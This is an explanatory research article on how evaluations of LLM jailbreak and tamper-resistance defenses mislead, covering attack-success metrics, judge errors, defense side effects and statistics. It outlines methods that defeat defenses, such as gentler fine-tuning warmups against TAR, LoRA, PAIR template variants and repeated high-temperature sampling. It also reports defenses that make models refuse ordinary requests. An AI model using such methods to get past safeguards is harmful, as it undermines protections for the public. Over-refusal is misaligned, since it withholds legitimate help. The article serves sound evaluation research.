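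When an attacker starts fine-tuning a model protected by TAR, the first gradients are enormous. Qi and colleagues suspect that these change the parameters so much that the model breaks, leaving the attacker with a low score. When they used a training schedule with a gentler start, the attack recovered most of the biology score every time, with no noticeable increase in computation. Defensive distillation had a similar weakness, though its gradients vanished instead of exploding. Anyone whose training run becomes unstable in the first few steps is likely to try a gentler start, so this attack doesn't require much knowledge of the defense.

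The test format also partly explains why the first public version of TAR scored low on the biology questions. It scored about 25% in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o grade the full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning.

Tamirisa and colleagues traced this weakness to their training data, where the examples meant to preserve the model's ordinary knowledge included a lot of the biology that TAR was supposed to remove. They cleaned the data and released a revised model, which scores near 25% in both formats. The five-run tests used this revised model, so cleaning the data fixed the problem with the prompt format but not the problem with random seeds.

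### What the defense cost

Qi and colleagues also tested TAR's side effects on a wider range of tasks than the original paper.

| Test | No defense | TAR, first version | TAR, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

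The original paper measured ordinary ability in its weapons experiments mainly with MMLU, where the score fell by about 10 points. The math and programming scores collapsed because the model often produced nonsense, a problem that a multiple-choice test like MMLU can miss because the model only has to pick the right letter. The revised version also garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" more than the first version did. The test scores are tilted in TAR's favor, because Qi and colleagues tried two prompt formats and reported the better one for each test.

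TAR also made the model more willing to answer other kinds of harmful requests, probably because the new training partly erased its earlier training to refuse.

### An average over 26 attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues did search over attack settings. Their final paper tests the biology defense against 26 fine-tuning attacks of 500 steps each, with three seeds per attack. In the main table, the average score after an attack is 35.2%, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model.

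However, none of the 26 attacks produced a score near 35%. Eighteen left the model at 30% or lower, two raised it to 43% or 44%, and six raised it to between 52% and 68%. An attacker would use one of those six. The most successful attack recovered about 95% of the above-chance score that the defense was supposed to remove.

The average also depends on how many versions of each attack it includes. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 biology attacks in the paper's first version fine-tuned the model on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small add-on to the model, and LoRA largely broke the defense. Adding 26 more attacks that all ended at 25% would lower the average from about 35% to 30% without any change to the model.

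A smaller search could have missed the problem. Someone who tested three of the 26 attacks, chosen at random, would have had a 44% chance of missing all six that worked best. The paper deserves credit for including those six and reporting the result for every attack. But it doesn't report the results for each seed, so the worst single run could be higher than 68%.

In the same tests, TAR was still much better than its rivals. The best of them, LLMU, scored 30% or lower after only two of the 26 attacks. TAR also did better on chemical and cyber weapons, where the most successful attacks reached 38% and 36%, compared with 48% and 46% for the undefended models. Those attacks recovered a little over half of the undefended models' score above guessing.

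### Limits the authors had stated

Both teams had disclosed some of the weaknesses. Rosati and colleagues wrote that fine-tuning at a high learning rate can break RepNoise, and Qi and colleagues mostly stayed within the range the original paper claimed to cover. Neither team claimed to defend against anything other than fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported the LoRA result, though Qi and colleagues note that the TAR security claims didn't emphasize it. The final TAR paper also says that attackers can eventually get around such a defense, and that it should supplement other measures.

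Qi and colleagues accept that the two methods may still make attacks harder in some cases, but they object to claims that go further than the tests. They suggest describing defenses the way burglary-resistant safes are rated. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar claim for TAR would be that it withstands 500 steps of these 18 kinds of fine-tuning.

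It is less clear whether the extra effort matters. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether the difficulty of obtaining harmful training data would hold attackers back. Qi and colleagues provide some evidence that it might not. Fine-tuning a model protected by RepNoise on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions, and a model protected by TAR recovered much of its biology score after fine-tuning on data the defense was meant to leave alone. They conclude that neither method really removes the dangerous knowledge.

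A defense can also be useful against accidents. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on economics texts, as an ordinary developer might. Its economics score rose by 5 points, while its WMDP biology score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. This was a single gentle fine-tuning run on an unrelated subject, but it suggests that TAR doesn't fail whenever somebody modifies the model.

### Thousands of steps or hundreds

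Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field. Papers proposing defenses often report that a model resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In tests by other researchers, the best result Casper and colleagues know of is resistance to several hundred fine-tuning steps.

The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because examples and steps are different units. Training on 10,000 examples takes about 313 steps at 32 examples per step, but 2,500 steps at four per step, as in the RepNoise tests. TAR gives a cleaner comparison because both of its claims are in steps. Its figure fell from 5,000 steps to 500 after the retest.

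Many developers never run such an attack. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported testing it with adversarial fine-tuning before release. For the other models, readers have no developer-reported results from even a weak attack of this kind.

### Attack papers select too

Researchers who propose an attack have the opposite incentive, since a high ASR makes their paper look better. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that attack papers often report one favorable configuration and that later papers then treat this figure as typical of the attack. They propose two additional measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) describes how far the best configuration is above the average one:

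$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{Best ASR}-\text{Mean ASR}}{\text{Best ASR}}$$

It is 0 if every configuration works equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of harmful requests for which at least one configuration succeeds. If $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of requests, $\mathcal{V}$ the set of configurations and $\mathcal{S}(v)$ the set of requests on which configuration $v$ succeeds, then

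$$\mathrm{UC}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\mathcal{S}(v)\right|}{|\mathcal{P}|}$$

Their first example is PAIR, an attack in which one language model keeps rewording a request based on the target model's replies. PAIR has three templates, each with a different style of persuasion for the attacking model to use. Maple and colleagues ran each template for one, two and three rounds on 100 harmful requests, for a total of nine configurations. The table shows the ASR against Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

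| Template | 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 19% | 42% | 53% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% |
| At least one of the three | 48% | 75% | 88% |

The best configuration has an attack success rate (ASR) of 69%, and the mean across the nine configurations is 39.7%. The VSM is therefore $(69-39.7)/69=0.425$, and the UC is 88%.

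A paper that reported only the 69% would overstate how well PAIR typically works, because an attacker who picked one of the nine configurations at random would expect 39.7%. It would also understate how exposed the model is. The best template failed on 31 requests, but another template succeeded on 19 of those. For any attack,

$$\text{Mean ASR}\le\text{Best ASR}\le\mathrm{UC},$$

since an average can't exceed the maximum and the union includes everything the best configuration achieved. The best ASR equals the UC only if the other configurations add no new requests.

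A real attacker can switch templates when one fails, so the best single configuration doesn't capture everything that attacker can do. Maple and colleagues consider the objection that this best case is the right figure to report because it represents what an attacker can do, and they agree that papers should keep reporting it. But readers can't work out the UC from success rates alone, because they would need to know which requests each configuration succeeded on.

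### What the two measures depend on

The number of rounds explains much of the PAIR example. The mean of 39.7% includes runs that stopped after one or two rounds, which would be expected to do worse than runs with three. When every template gets three rounds, the mean rises to 59% and the VSM falls from 0.425 to 0.145. The choice of template therefore matters much less than the headline figure suggests.

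The UC has a similar problem. Using all three templates gives the attacker up to nine rounds per request, while the best configuration had three. If the templates succeeded independently, their union would be about 93%, higher than the 88% observed, so they don't seem especially good at succeeding where the others fail. Running the best template three times might have done about as well, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The 88% is still a real risk for a defender if the attacker can use nine rounds.

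The second example is bijection learning, which teaches the target model a code and then sends the harmful request in that code. Maple and colleagues tested 36 configurations on three small models. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration succeeded on 81% of requests and the average success rate across configurations was 15.9%, for a VSM of 0.803. Each of the 100 requests succeeded under at least one configuration.

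The VSM also depends on how many poor configurations the researchers include. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best ASR was 17%, the mean was 2.7% and the VSM was 0.842. But 24 of the 36 configurations never succeeded on that model. Without them, the mean would be 8.1% and the VSM about 0.52, while the UC would stay at 43%. A VSM is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the configurations and some reason to think an attacker would use them.

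A defense team could easily run a weak attack by accident. In the same results, the configuration that reached 81% on Mistral-7B succeeded on only 1% of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, where two others reached 17%. A team that copied the best configuration for Mistral and tested a new defense on Llama would have found almost no successful attacks, with or without the defense.

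## How can the choice of metric decide the verdict?

Researchers can make either of two defenses look better from the same set of model outputs by changing how they count repeated attempts. In a hypothetical test with 100 harmful goals, defense A stops every attempt at 90 goals and no attempt at the other 10, while defense B lets through 5% of attempts at every goal. Averaged over all goals, 10% of attempts succeed against A and 5% against B. But an attacker who gets ten tries per goal achieves only 10 goals against A and about 40 against B.

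### Three rates from one set of outputs

Let $S_{i,k}$ be 1 if attempt $k$ at goal $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails, with $n$ goals and $K$ attempts at each. Papers use the name "attack success rate" (ASR) for all of these quantities:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}S_{i,k},\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{@K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{k}S_{i,k},\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{j}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}S_{i,j}$$

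$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{avg}}$ is the share of all attempts that succeed. $\mathrm{ASR}_{j}$ uses a single attempt fixed in advance, such as the first one or the last step of an automated search. $\mathrm{ASR}_{@K}$ is the share of goals for which at least one of the $K$ attempts succeeds, so it can never be lower than the other two. Union Coverage is the same calculation as $\mathrm{ASR}_{@K}$, with attack configurations in place of attempts.

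If each attempt at a goal independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is $1-0.99^{392}$, or about 98%. A defense that stops 99% of attempts at every goal therefore has an average ASR of 1% but an ASR within 392 attempts of 98%. The average would also be 1% if attempts at one goal in 100 always succeeded and attempts at the rest always failed, but then the ASR within 392 attempts would still be 1%.

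*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two attacks, Generation Exploitation and GCG. Huang and colleagues had proposed Generation Exploitation, which changes only the settings a model uses to pick its words. They tried 49 combinations of settings and sampled eight replies from each, for 392 replies per goal. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking reply, and the goal counted as achieved if the judge also found that reply harmful. GCG got one reply per goal, generated after 500 steps of search. On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, the reported success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

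They also reran the experiment to find out how much of the effect came from the counting. The success rate of a single reply stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, while the success rate within 49 tries rose steadily with temperature. A higher temperature had mostly given many requests a small chance of success per try where they had almost none before, which adds up to a large chance over 49 tries. It had mostly not made a typical reply more dangerous.

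Repeating a plain request can work about as well as an elaborate attack. In a comparison by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached a success rate of 88% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, with roughly 50 tries per goal. Chouldechova and colleagues reached 83% by sending the same requests 50 times each at a high temperature, with no jailbreak. Their judge was slightly different, so the five-point gap means little.

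Luo and Han report that plain requests succeed more often as the number of tries grows. On Vicuna, the success rate was 58% within 5 tries, 83% within 15, 94% within 36 and 98% within 80. On GPT-4o, it was 7%, 7%, 8% and 11% for the same numbers of tries. The four attacks they tested with 80 tries all use a language model to write the prompts, and they scored between 70% and 91% on Vicuna, below the 98% for plain requests. To keep such comparisons fair, Luo and Han fix the total number of queries per goal, so an attack with several variants has to divide that total among them.

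The right attack budget depends on the threat model. A provider that closes accounts after a few suspicious messages may care most about success within five tries, while someone attacking a downloaded model can make thousands. A comparison of two defenses needs to use the same budget for both.

### When are two rates comparable?

An ASR estimates an underlying probability, which depends on the attacker's harmful goals, what the attacker is allowed to do and what counts as success. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, two ASRs can be meaningfully compared if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing (conceptual coherence) and each ASR is a sound estimate of its own probability (measurement validity). If either condition fails, more prompts and tighter error bars don't help. The comparison between Generation Exploitation and GCG lacks conceptual coherence, because the first ASR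 measures success within 392 tries and the second measures success in one.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of poor measurement validity is a set of 160 requests that Chu and colleagues wrote to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, the models answered between 31% and 52% of them. One of these supposedly harmful requests is for tips on using adult dating apps. In the category of political activities, the jailbreaks reached an attack success rate above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Chu and colleagues presented as a striking failure, given OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in that category against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that were plainly allowed. Several are only questions about whether the model *can* do something, such as write campaign material.

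Prompts like these also distort tests of defenses. A defense that makes the model refuse to discuss dating apps gets credit for stopping an attack, although it has made the model less useful. An overcautious defense can then beat a more precise one on both the ASR and the number of "attacks" it blocks.

Comparisons between types of harm have a similar weakness, because nobody has matched the prompts for difficulty. A model may have a higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech only because the adult content prompts were easier. Even when two models are tested with the same procedure, their scores aren't comparable if one model's training data included the benchmark.

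Readers often can't tell whether two rates are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their published code. Even "Top-1" has two meanings: Chu and colleagues use it for success with at least one variant per goal, while the paper on the GPTFuzzer attack uses it for the ASR of the single best variant. Researchers usually can't recalculate a rate afterwards unless the result of every attempt was saved.

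Their objection applies only to rates used for comparison. A tester who finds one working attack has shown that the system is vulnerable, whatever the ASR.

### How a judge's mistakes can favor one defense

A judge can miss a real success or count a harmless reply as one. Let $\alpha$ be the true ASR. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected reported ASR is

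$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The reported rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different errors on each system. On the first, it detects 90% of successful attacks and counts 30% of failed ones as successes. On the second, it detects 76% and miscounts 16%.

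False alarms matter most when the true ASR is low, as it should be for a good defense. For example, one defense might have a true ASR of 2% but make the model ramble, so that the judge counts 6% of failed attempts as successes. Another might have a true ASR of 5% but make the model refuse curtly, so that the judge miscounts only 1% of failed attempts. If the judge catches 90% of real successes in both cases, the better defense will get a reported ASR of about 7.7% and the worse one about 5.5%.

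Switching judges has reversed a published ranking of two models' robustness to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose attack had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

Early jailbreak papers often counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared that method and several other judges with human ratings. They collected 1,361 replies from four models, using 17 jailbreaks, and took the median of five people's scores for each reply. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, scores a refusal 0 and any other reply from 0 to 1, by averaging how specific and how convincing it is. The table shows how far some of the judges were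 from the human scores, on the same 0-to-1 scale, and how well their rankings of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking.

| Judge | Average error | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| Judge prompt from the PAIR attack | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT (scoring by rubric) | +0.01 | 0.85 |

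Searching replies for refusal phrases tended to rank the jailbreaks in reverse order. One reason, Souly and colleagues found, is that jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals also tend to make the model less capable. One paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried the method, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

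A search for refusal phrases would also be unfair to some defenses. It would favor defenses that train a model to recite a standard refusal and penalize one like Circuit Breakers, which makes the model produce nonsense when someone asks for something harmful. The nonsense contains no refusal phrase, so the search would count it as a successful attack.

Newer judges do more than match phrases, but researchers disagree about how reliable they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the audit that found judges performing near chance, collected human labels for 6,642 replies from four open models under five kinds of attack. A version of StrongREJECT had flagged all of these replies as harmful, but the human labels matched in only 1,437 cases. The audit then tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. On requests sent without a jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier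 correctly judged 45% of one model's replies and 58% of another's.

The same classifier did far better in Mu's (2026) *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, where it agreed with people on 88.3% of 400 labeled replies. StrongREJECT reached 89.5%, and JADES, a judge that splits each request into smaller questions, reached 92.3%. On a second set of 330 replies, JADES reached 95.2% and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the failed attempts as successful.

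Part of the difference comes from how the researchers chose the replies. The audit labeled only replies that one judge had already flagged, so it left out most of the easy refusals, which judges seldom get wrong. Its near-chance accuracy therefore applies to hard cases, not to a whole benchmark. Mu's second set also leaves out refusals, though, so this can't be the full explanation. The audit also included an attack that makes up to 10,000 tries per request, which gives a judge many chances to raise a false alarm. Mu's results may somewhat favor JADES, because the same paper introduced both JADES and the set of 400.

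A judge can have high accuracy even when many of the successes it reports are false. Only 73 of the 330 replies in Mu's second set were real successes, so a judge that labeled every reply "failed" would be right 78% of the time. The judge from the benchmark JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the successes it reported were false.

A judge's false alarms also add up when an attack needs only one success in many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 3.9% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, a defense that stops every attack will have a measured ASR of 86% within 50 attempts. The real figure would be lower, because errors tend to repeat on similar replies and plain refusals are easy to judge. But the effect does appear in the audit, where the many-attempt attack on one model had the highest ASR of the attacks compared before a correction for the judge's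 false alarms and the lowest after it.

Using several judges together did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. A more reliable check is to have people label a sample of replies from each defended model and estimate the TPR and FPR separately for each. The true rate is then

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

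In the invented example, this correction turns the rambling defense's 7.7% back into 2%. It works badly when the judge is close to guessing, because the denominator is close to zero. Neither the audit nor Mu's test covers models with added defenses, so an accuracy figure copied from either is a poor substitute for new labels.

### What a lone ASR leaves out

Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys on jailbreaks. By their count, 20 evaluated attacks by attack success rate alone. In their comparison table, only five are marked as checking whether defenses preserve the model's ordinary abilities. Papers proposing a single defense weren't among the 28, and they may do better or worse.

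Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, measured such side effects for 11 defenses on six open models. Their safety test used plainly worded unsafe requests, without jailbreaks, so it doesn't measure how well the defenses stop a determined attacker. The researchers also sent the models ordinary requests, harmless requests that contain alarming words, and questions on math, law, health and following instructions. The table gives some of the results for Mistral-7B.

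| Defense | Unsafe requests answered | Ordinary requests refused | Alarming but harmless requests refused | Grade-school math correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 55% |
| Self-Defend | 1.0% | 67.7% | 80.8% | 1% |
| PriorityGoal | 10.6% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 48% |
| Intention Analysis | 14.0% | 2.8% | 5.2% | 1% |
| SmoothLLM | 27.5% | 3.5% | 2.4% | 44% |
| PPL | 27.5% | 43.3% | 11.6% | 55% |

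Self-Defend, which has the model examine a request before answering, has by far the best score in the first column. It also makes Mistral refuse two-thirds of ordinary requests and fail almost every math problem. Refusal rates don't capture all of the harm a defense can do to a model's usefulness, since Intention Analysis seldom refuses ordinary requests but still reduces the model's math score to almost nothing.

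These side effects vary widely between models. On Llama-3.1-8B, Self-Defend left the math score at 81% and raised refusals of ordinary requests only from 1.6% to 4.4%, but accuracy on health questions fell from 53% to 14%. PriorityGoal, which looks like a decent compromise on Mistral, cut Llama's math score to 8% and raised the share of unsafe requests it answered from 7.5% to 25.6%.

PPL blocks requests whose wording is statistically unusual. Zhang and colleagues say it is often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because it barely affects accuracy and adds little overhead. That recommendation is hard to accept, because in their own results PPL refused 43% to 45% of ordinary requests on all six models, compared with less than 3% without it. The near-identical rates suggest a badly chosen threshold, since the filter looks only at the request and would block much the same ones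 for any model.

Defenses also add expense and delay. SmoothLLM runs the model on several altered copies of each request, and on Llama-3.1-8B it increased response time and energy use by more than 400%. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the filter LlamaGuard added 0.8 seconds of delay, while Aligner, which has another model rewrite the reply, added almost 30 seconds. A defense that slow would probably be impractical for a customer service chatbot, even with a low ASR.

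A defense may also reduce one risk and increase another, as TAR did when it made a model more willing to answer other kinds of harmful requests. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, looked for such effects in 32 defended models. They built 18 by applying six defenses to three base models, and defense developers had released the other 14. The defenses targeted harmful content, social bias or leaks of private data. Meng and colleagues compared each defended model with its original on the risks its defense did not target, running every test five times with matched random seeds.

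Excluding 26 comparisons in which both the original risk and the change were tiny left 166. In 128 of these (77.1%), a risk that the defense didn't target changed by a statistically significant amount, rising in 83 cases and falling in 45. With 166 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about eight significant results, so running many tests doesn't explain the overall finding. But the five runs differed only in how the model sampled its words, so the significance tests don't account for random variation from training the defense or choosing the prompts. Some of the significant changes are also small, only 2% or 3% in relative terms.

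In the 18 models that the team built, 42 risks rose and 37 fell. In the released models, 41 rose and 8 fell. The released models differ in size and training, so it isn't clear why they did worse.

An easy test can hide an increase in privacy leakage. One defense against harmful content, applied to a Mistral model, did not change how the model responded to direct requests for private information. But when Meng and colleagues tried to extract email addresses from the training data, the leakage rate was 60% higher, in relative terms, than before the defense was applied.

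They also checked whether any further training would have had the same effect. They selected four cases in which a defense had raised a risk it didn't target, and trained the original model on math problems for the same number of steps. In one case, a privacy defense had raised compliance with requests for illegal acts by 35%, while the math training lowered it by 6%. In another, a defense against bias raised it by 56% and the math training raised it by 20%. Some of the damage may therefore come from further training itself, but the defenses did more damage than the math training.

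### Comparing defenses at equal utility

Most defenses can be made stricter, so a lower ASR may only mean that the developers chose a stricter setting. In the invented filter example, a threshold of 0.5 gave an ASR of 12% and blocked 2% of harmless requests. Suppose a rival has a lower ASR, 8%, but blocks 5% of harmless requests. If the team lowers its threshold until its filter also blocks 5%, and the ASR drops to 6%, the team's filter is the better defense when both block 5% of harmless requests.

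To compare defenses this way, researchers fix the largest acceptable share of harmless refusals, $h$, and find the lowest ASR that each defense can reach within it. If $H_d(\theta)$ is the share of harmless requests that defense $d$ refuses at setting $\theta$, the figure to compare is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_d(h)=\min_{\theta:\,H_d(\theta)\le h}\mathrm{ASR}(d,\theta)$$

The researchers still have to choose $\theta$ on separate prompts, or the winner's curse will lower the result. They should also choose $h$ before seeing the results, because one defense may do better at $h = 1\%$ and the other at $h = 5\%$.

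A useful minimum standard is a defense that refuses requests at random. Refusing a random share $q$ of all requests lowers the ASR from $\alpha$ to $(1-q)\alpha$ without any ability to recognize an attack. On Mistral, PPL raised refusals of the alarming but harmless requests from 0.4% to 11.6%. Refusing about 11% of all requests at random would have the same effect, and would cut the share of unsafe requests answered from 28.0% to 24.9%. PPL only cut it to 27.5%, so it did worse than random refusal on this test, though the test didn't include the strings of gibberish that PPL is designed to catch. Self-Defend did better than random refusal. It refused 80.8% of the harmless requests and answered 1.0% of the unsafe ones, whereas random refusal with the same rate of harmless refusals would leave 5.4% of unsafe requests answered.

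Luo and Han use a looser version of this idea. Before testing the defenses against attacks, they group similar combinations of defenses and keep the four in each group that best preserve the quality of ordinary answers. This removes the combinations that degrade those answers most, but the ones that remain can still differ in utility.

Whether two defenses have equal utility also depends on what the researchers measure. PPL refuses 43% of ordinary requests but matches undefended Mistral exactly on math, so a comparison at equal math accuracy would miss those refusals. A defense for a coding assistant and one for a medical chatbot may need different tests. If a defense has no adjustable setting, researchers can only compare it with another defense at equal utility by tuning the other defense to match.

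### Averages that hid the failures

A defense can score well on average while failing completely for a few people. Michael Aerni, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr showed this in 2024 for defenses meant to stop a model from revealing whose data it was trained on. The usual test is a membership inference attack, in which the attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. Most records are hard to single out because they resemble many others, but unusual ones are much easier. A defense that hides 999 of 1,000 records and fully exposes the last one would look almost perfect on average.

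Aerni and colleagues retested five such defenses with stronger attacks, focusing on the most vulnerable records, and found that earlier evaluations had underestimated the leakage about tenfold. None of the five could compete with DP-SGD, an older method that adds noise during training, when DP-SGD was properly tuned to preserve the model's accuracy. The average was only part of the problem, since the earlier tests had also used weak attacks and left out this baseline.

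Research on image classifiers has a different example. In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correct class wins on a share $p$ of the copies, then no change to the picture smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice, researchers use a cautious estimate of $p$ from a finite number of copies. They often compare methods by the average certified radius, which is the mean of $R$ over all test pictures, with a misclassified picture counting as zero.

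The radius grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so a few very easy pictures can make up for many failures. A classifier that gets 90% of the noisy copies right for every picture has an average radius of $1.28\sigma$. Another classifier might get every copy right for 40% of the pictures and misclassify the rest. With 100,000 copies and the usual 99.9% confidence level, each of its successes has a radius of about $3.8\sigma$. Its average is therefore $1.52\sigma$, which is higher than the first classifier's even though it misclassifies most of the pictures.

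Chenhao Sun and colleagues made this criticism in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024). They proved that a trivial classifier can reach an arbitrarily large average radius, given enough noisy copies. They also found that training methods that raised the average consistently made classifiers less robust on hard pictures. To show how misleading the metric was, they matched or beat the best published averages on CIFAR-10 with tricks such as discarding the hard pictures during training. Averaging the certificates was misleading even though each picture's certificate is mathematically valid.

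### Five chances to find a difference

Reporting more metrics helps readers see these failures, but it also gives a useless defense more chances to look good. If a team compares the defense with a baseline on five independent metrics and tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one wrongly favors the defense is

$$1-(1-0.05)^5\approx 23\%$$

If a defense has no real effect but one metric favors it by luck, a paper that puts that metric in its abstract reports a correctly calculated result that will very likely disappear in a retest. The chance that at least one of the five metrics favors the defense by luck is lower when they are calculated from the same outputs, as the average ASR and the ASR within ten attempts are, because such metrics are usually correlated. If all five always agreed, the chance would be 5%.

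The usual reply is that researchers can legitimately use several metrics if they name the main one in advance. In medical trials, investigators register a primary outcome before the trial starts, and a good result on another outcome can't make up for a failure on that one. A team testing a defense could similarly commit to measuring the ASR within ten attempts, using a particular judge and allowing the defense to refuse at most 2% of harmless requests. The chance of a false positive on that metric stays at 5% however many others the paper reports.

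Extra metrics are also less of a problem when a defense has to pass all of them. A team that claims success only if the ASR falls and both accuracy and refusals stay within set limits is less likely to succeed by luck. The 23% figure applies when a win on any one of the five metrics is enough.

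## What does counting wins across models and benchmarks hide?

A count of wins leaves out how large the wins are, how certain they are, and how the authors chose which results to count. In one test of jailbreak defenses, the filter PPL did better than no defense on all six models, but the average share of unsafe requests that the models answered fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Another defense did better on only five of the six, but it lowered the average share by 8.8 points.

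Suppose a team compares its defense with a baseline on four models and three benchmarks, which gives a results table with 12 cells. A win tally is the number of cells in which the defense has a lower attack success rate (ASR) than the baseline, as in "best in 10 of 12 settings".

### Twelve coin flips

If the defense is no better than the baseline, each cell is like the toss of a fair coin, and the chance of at least $w$ wins is

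$$P(W\ge w)=\frac{1}{2^{12}}\sum_{k=w}^{12}\binom{12}{k}$$

Eight or more wins out of 12 would occur by chance about 19% of the time, and ten or more about 2%, so eight wins are weak evidence while ten look convincing. The calculation assumes that there are no ties, that the cells are independent, that both sides are equally likely to win each cell, and that the team would have reported the same 12 cells whatever the outcome.

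Statisticians call this the sign test. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) examined how papers at a large machine learning conference compared methods between 1999 and 2003. Each year, up to 9% of the relevant papers counted wins, and up to 16% counted only the statistically significant ones. Demšar argues that the second practice is less reliable, although it sounds more careful. If one method beats another on all of 1,000 independent data sets, it is almost certainly better, even if no single win is significant.

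Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which makes some use of the size of the differences. The researcher ranks the differences $d_i$ from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks of the wins and of the losses:

$$R^+=\sum_{d_i>0}\mathrm{rank}(|d_i|),\qquad R^-=\sum_{d_i<0}\mathrm{rank}(|d_i|)$$

In Demšar's example, a tuned decision-tree program beat the untuned version on ten data sets, tied on two and lost on two. Counting each tie as half a win gives 11 wins out of 14. Demšar calls this significant at the 5% level, but the exact probability of a result at least this lopsided in either direction by chance is 5.7%. The signed-rank test, which splits the ranks of ties between the two sums, gives rank sums of 93 and 12. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The evidence from this test is stronger because both losses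 were small.

### Best of ten in every cell

Now suppose the defense is useless, but the team tries ten settings in every cell and reports the best, while running the baseline once. Each cell then has 11 scores that are equally likely to be the lowest, and the defense owns ten of them. It wins each cell with probability 10/11, so the team can expect 10.9 wins out of 12. The chance of at least ten is

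$$\sum_{w=10}^{12}\binom{12}{w}\left(\frac{10}{11}\right)^{w}\left(\frac{1}{11}\right)^{12-w}\approx 91\%$$

This assumes that all 11 scores come from the same distribution, without ties, and that the cells are independent. (The expected 10.9 wins don't depend on independence.)

Testing every setting on the same prompts reduces the winner's curse, but it doesn't make the tally of wins any less inflated. If each score has a standard error of 4 points and any two scores have a correlation of 0.9, the defense's expected lead is about 2 points, yet it wins 10.9 cells on average. Readers might suspect luck if they saw how small the leads were, but the tally alone would probably impress them.

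Each of the ten settings has about a 2% chance of reaching ten wins. If the team had to use one setting for the whole table and chose the one with the most wins, the chance of reaching ten would therefore be at most 19%.

### Cells that agree

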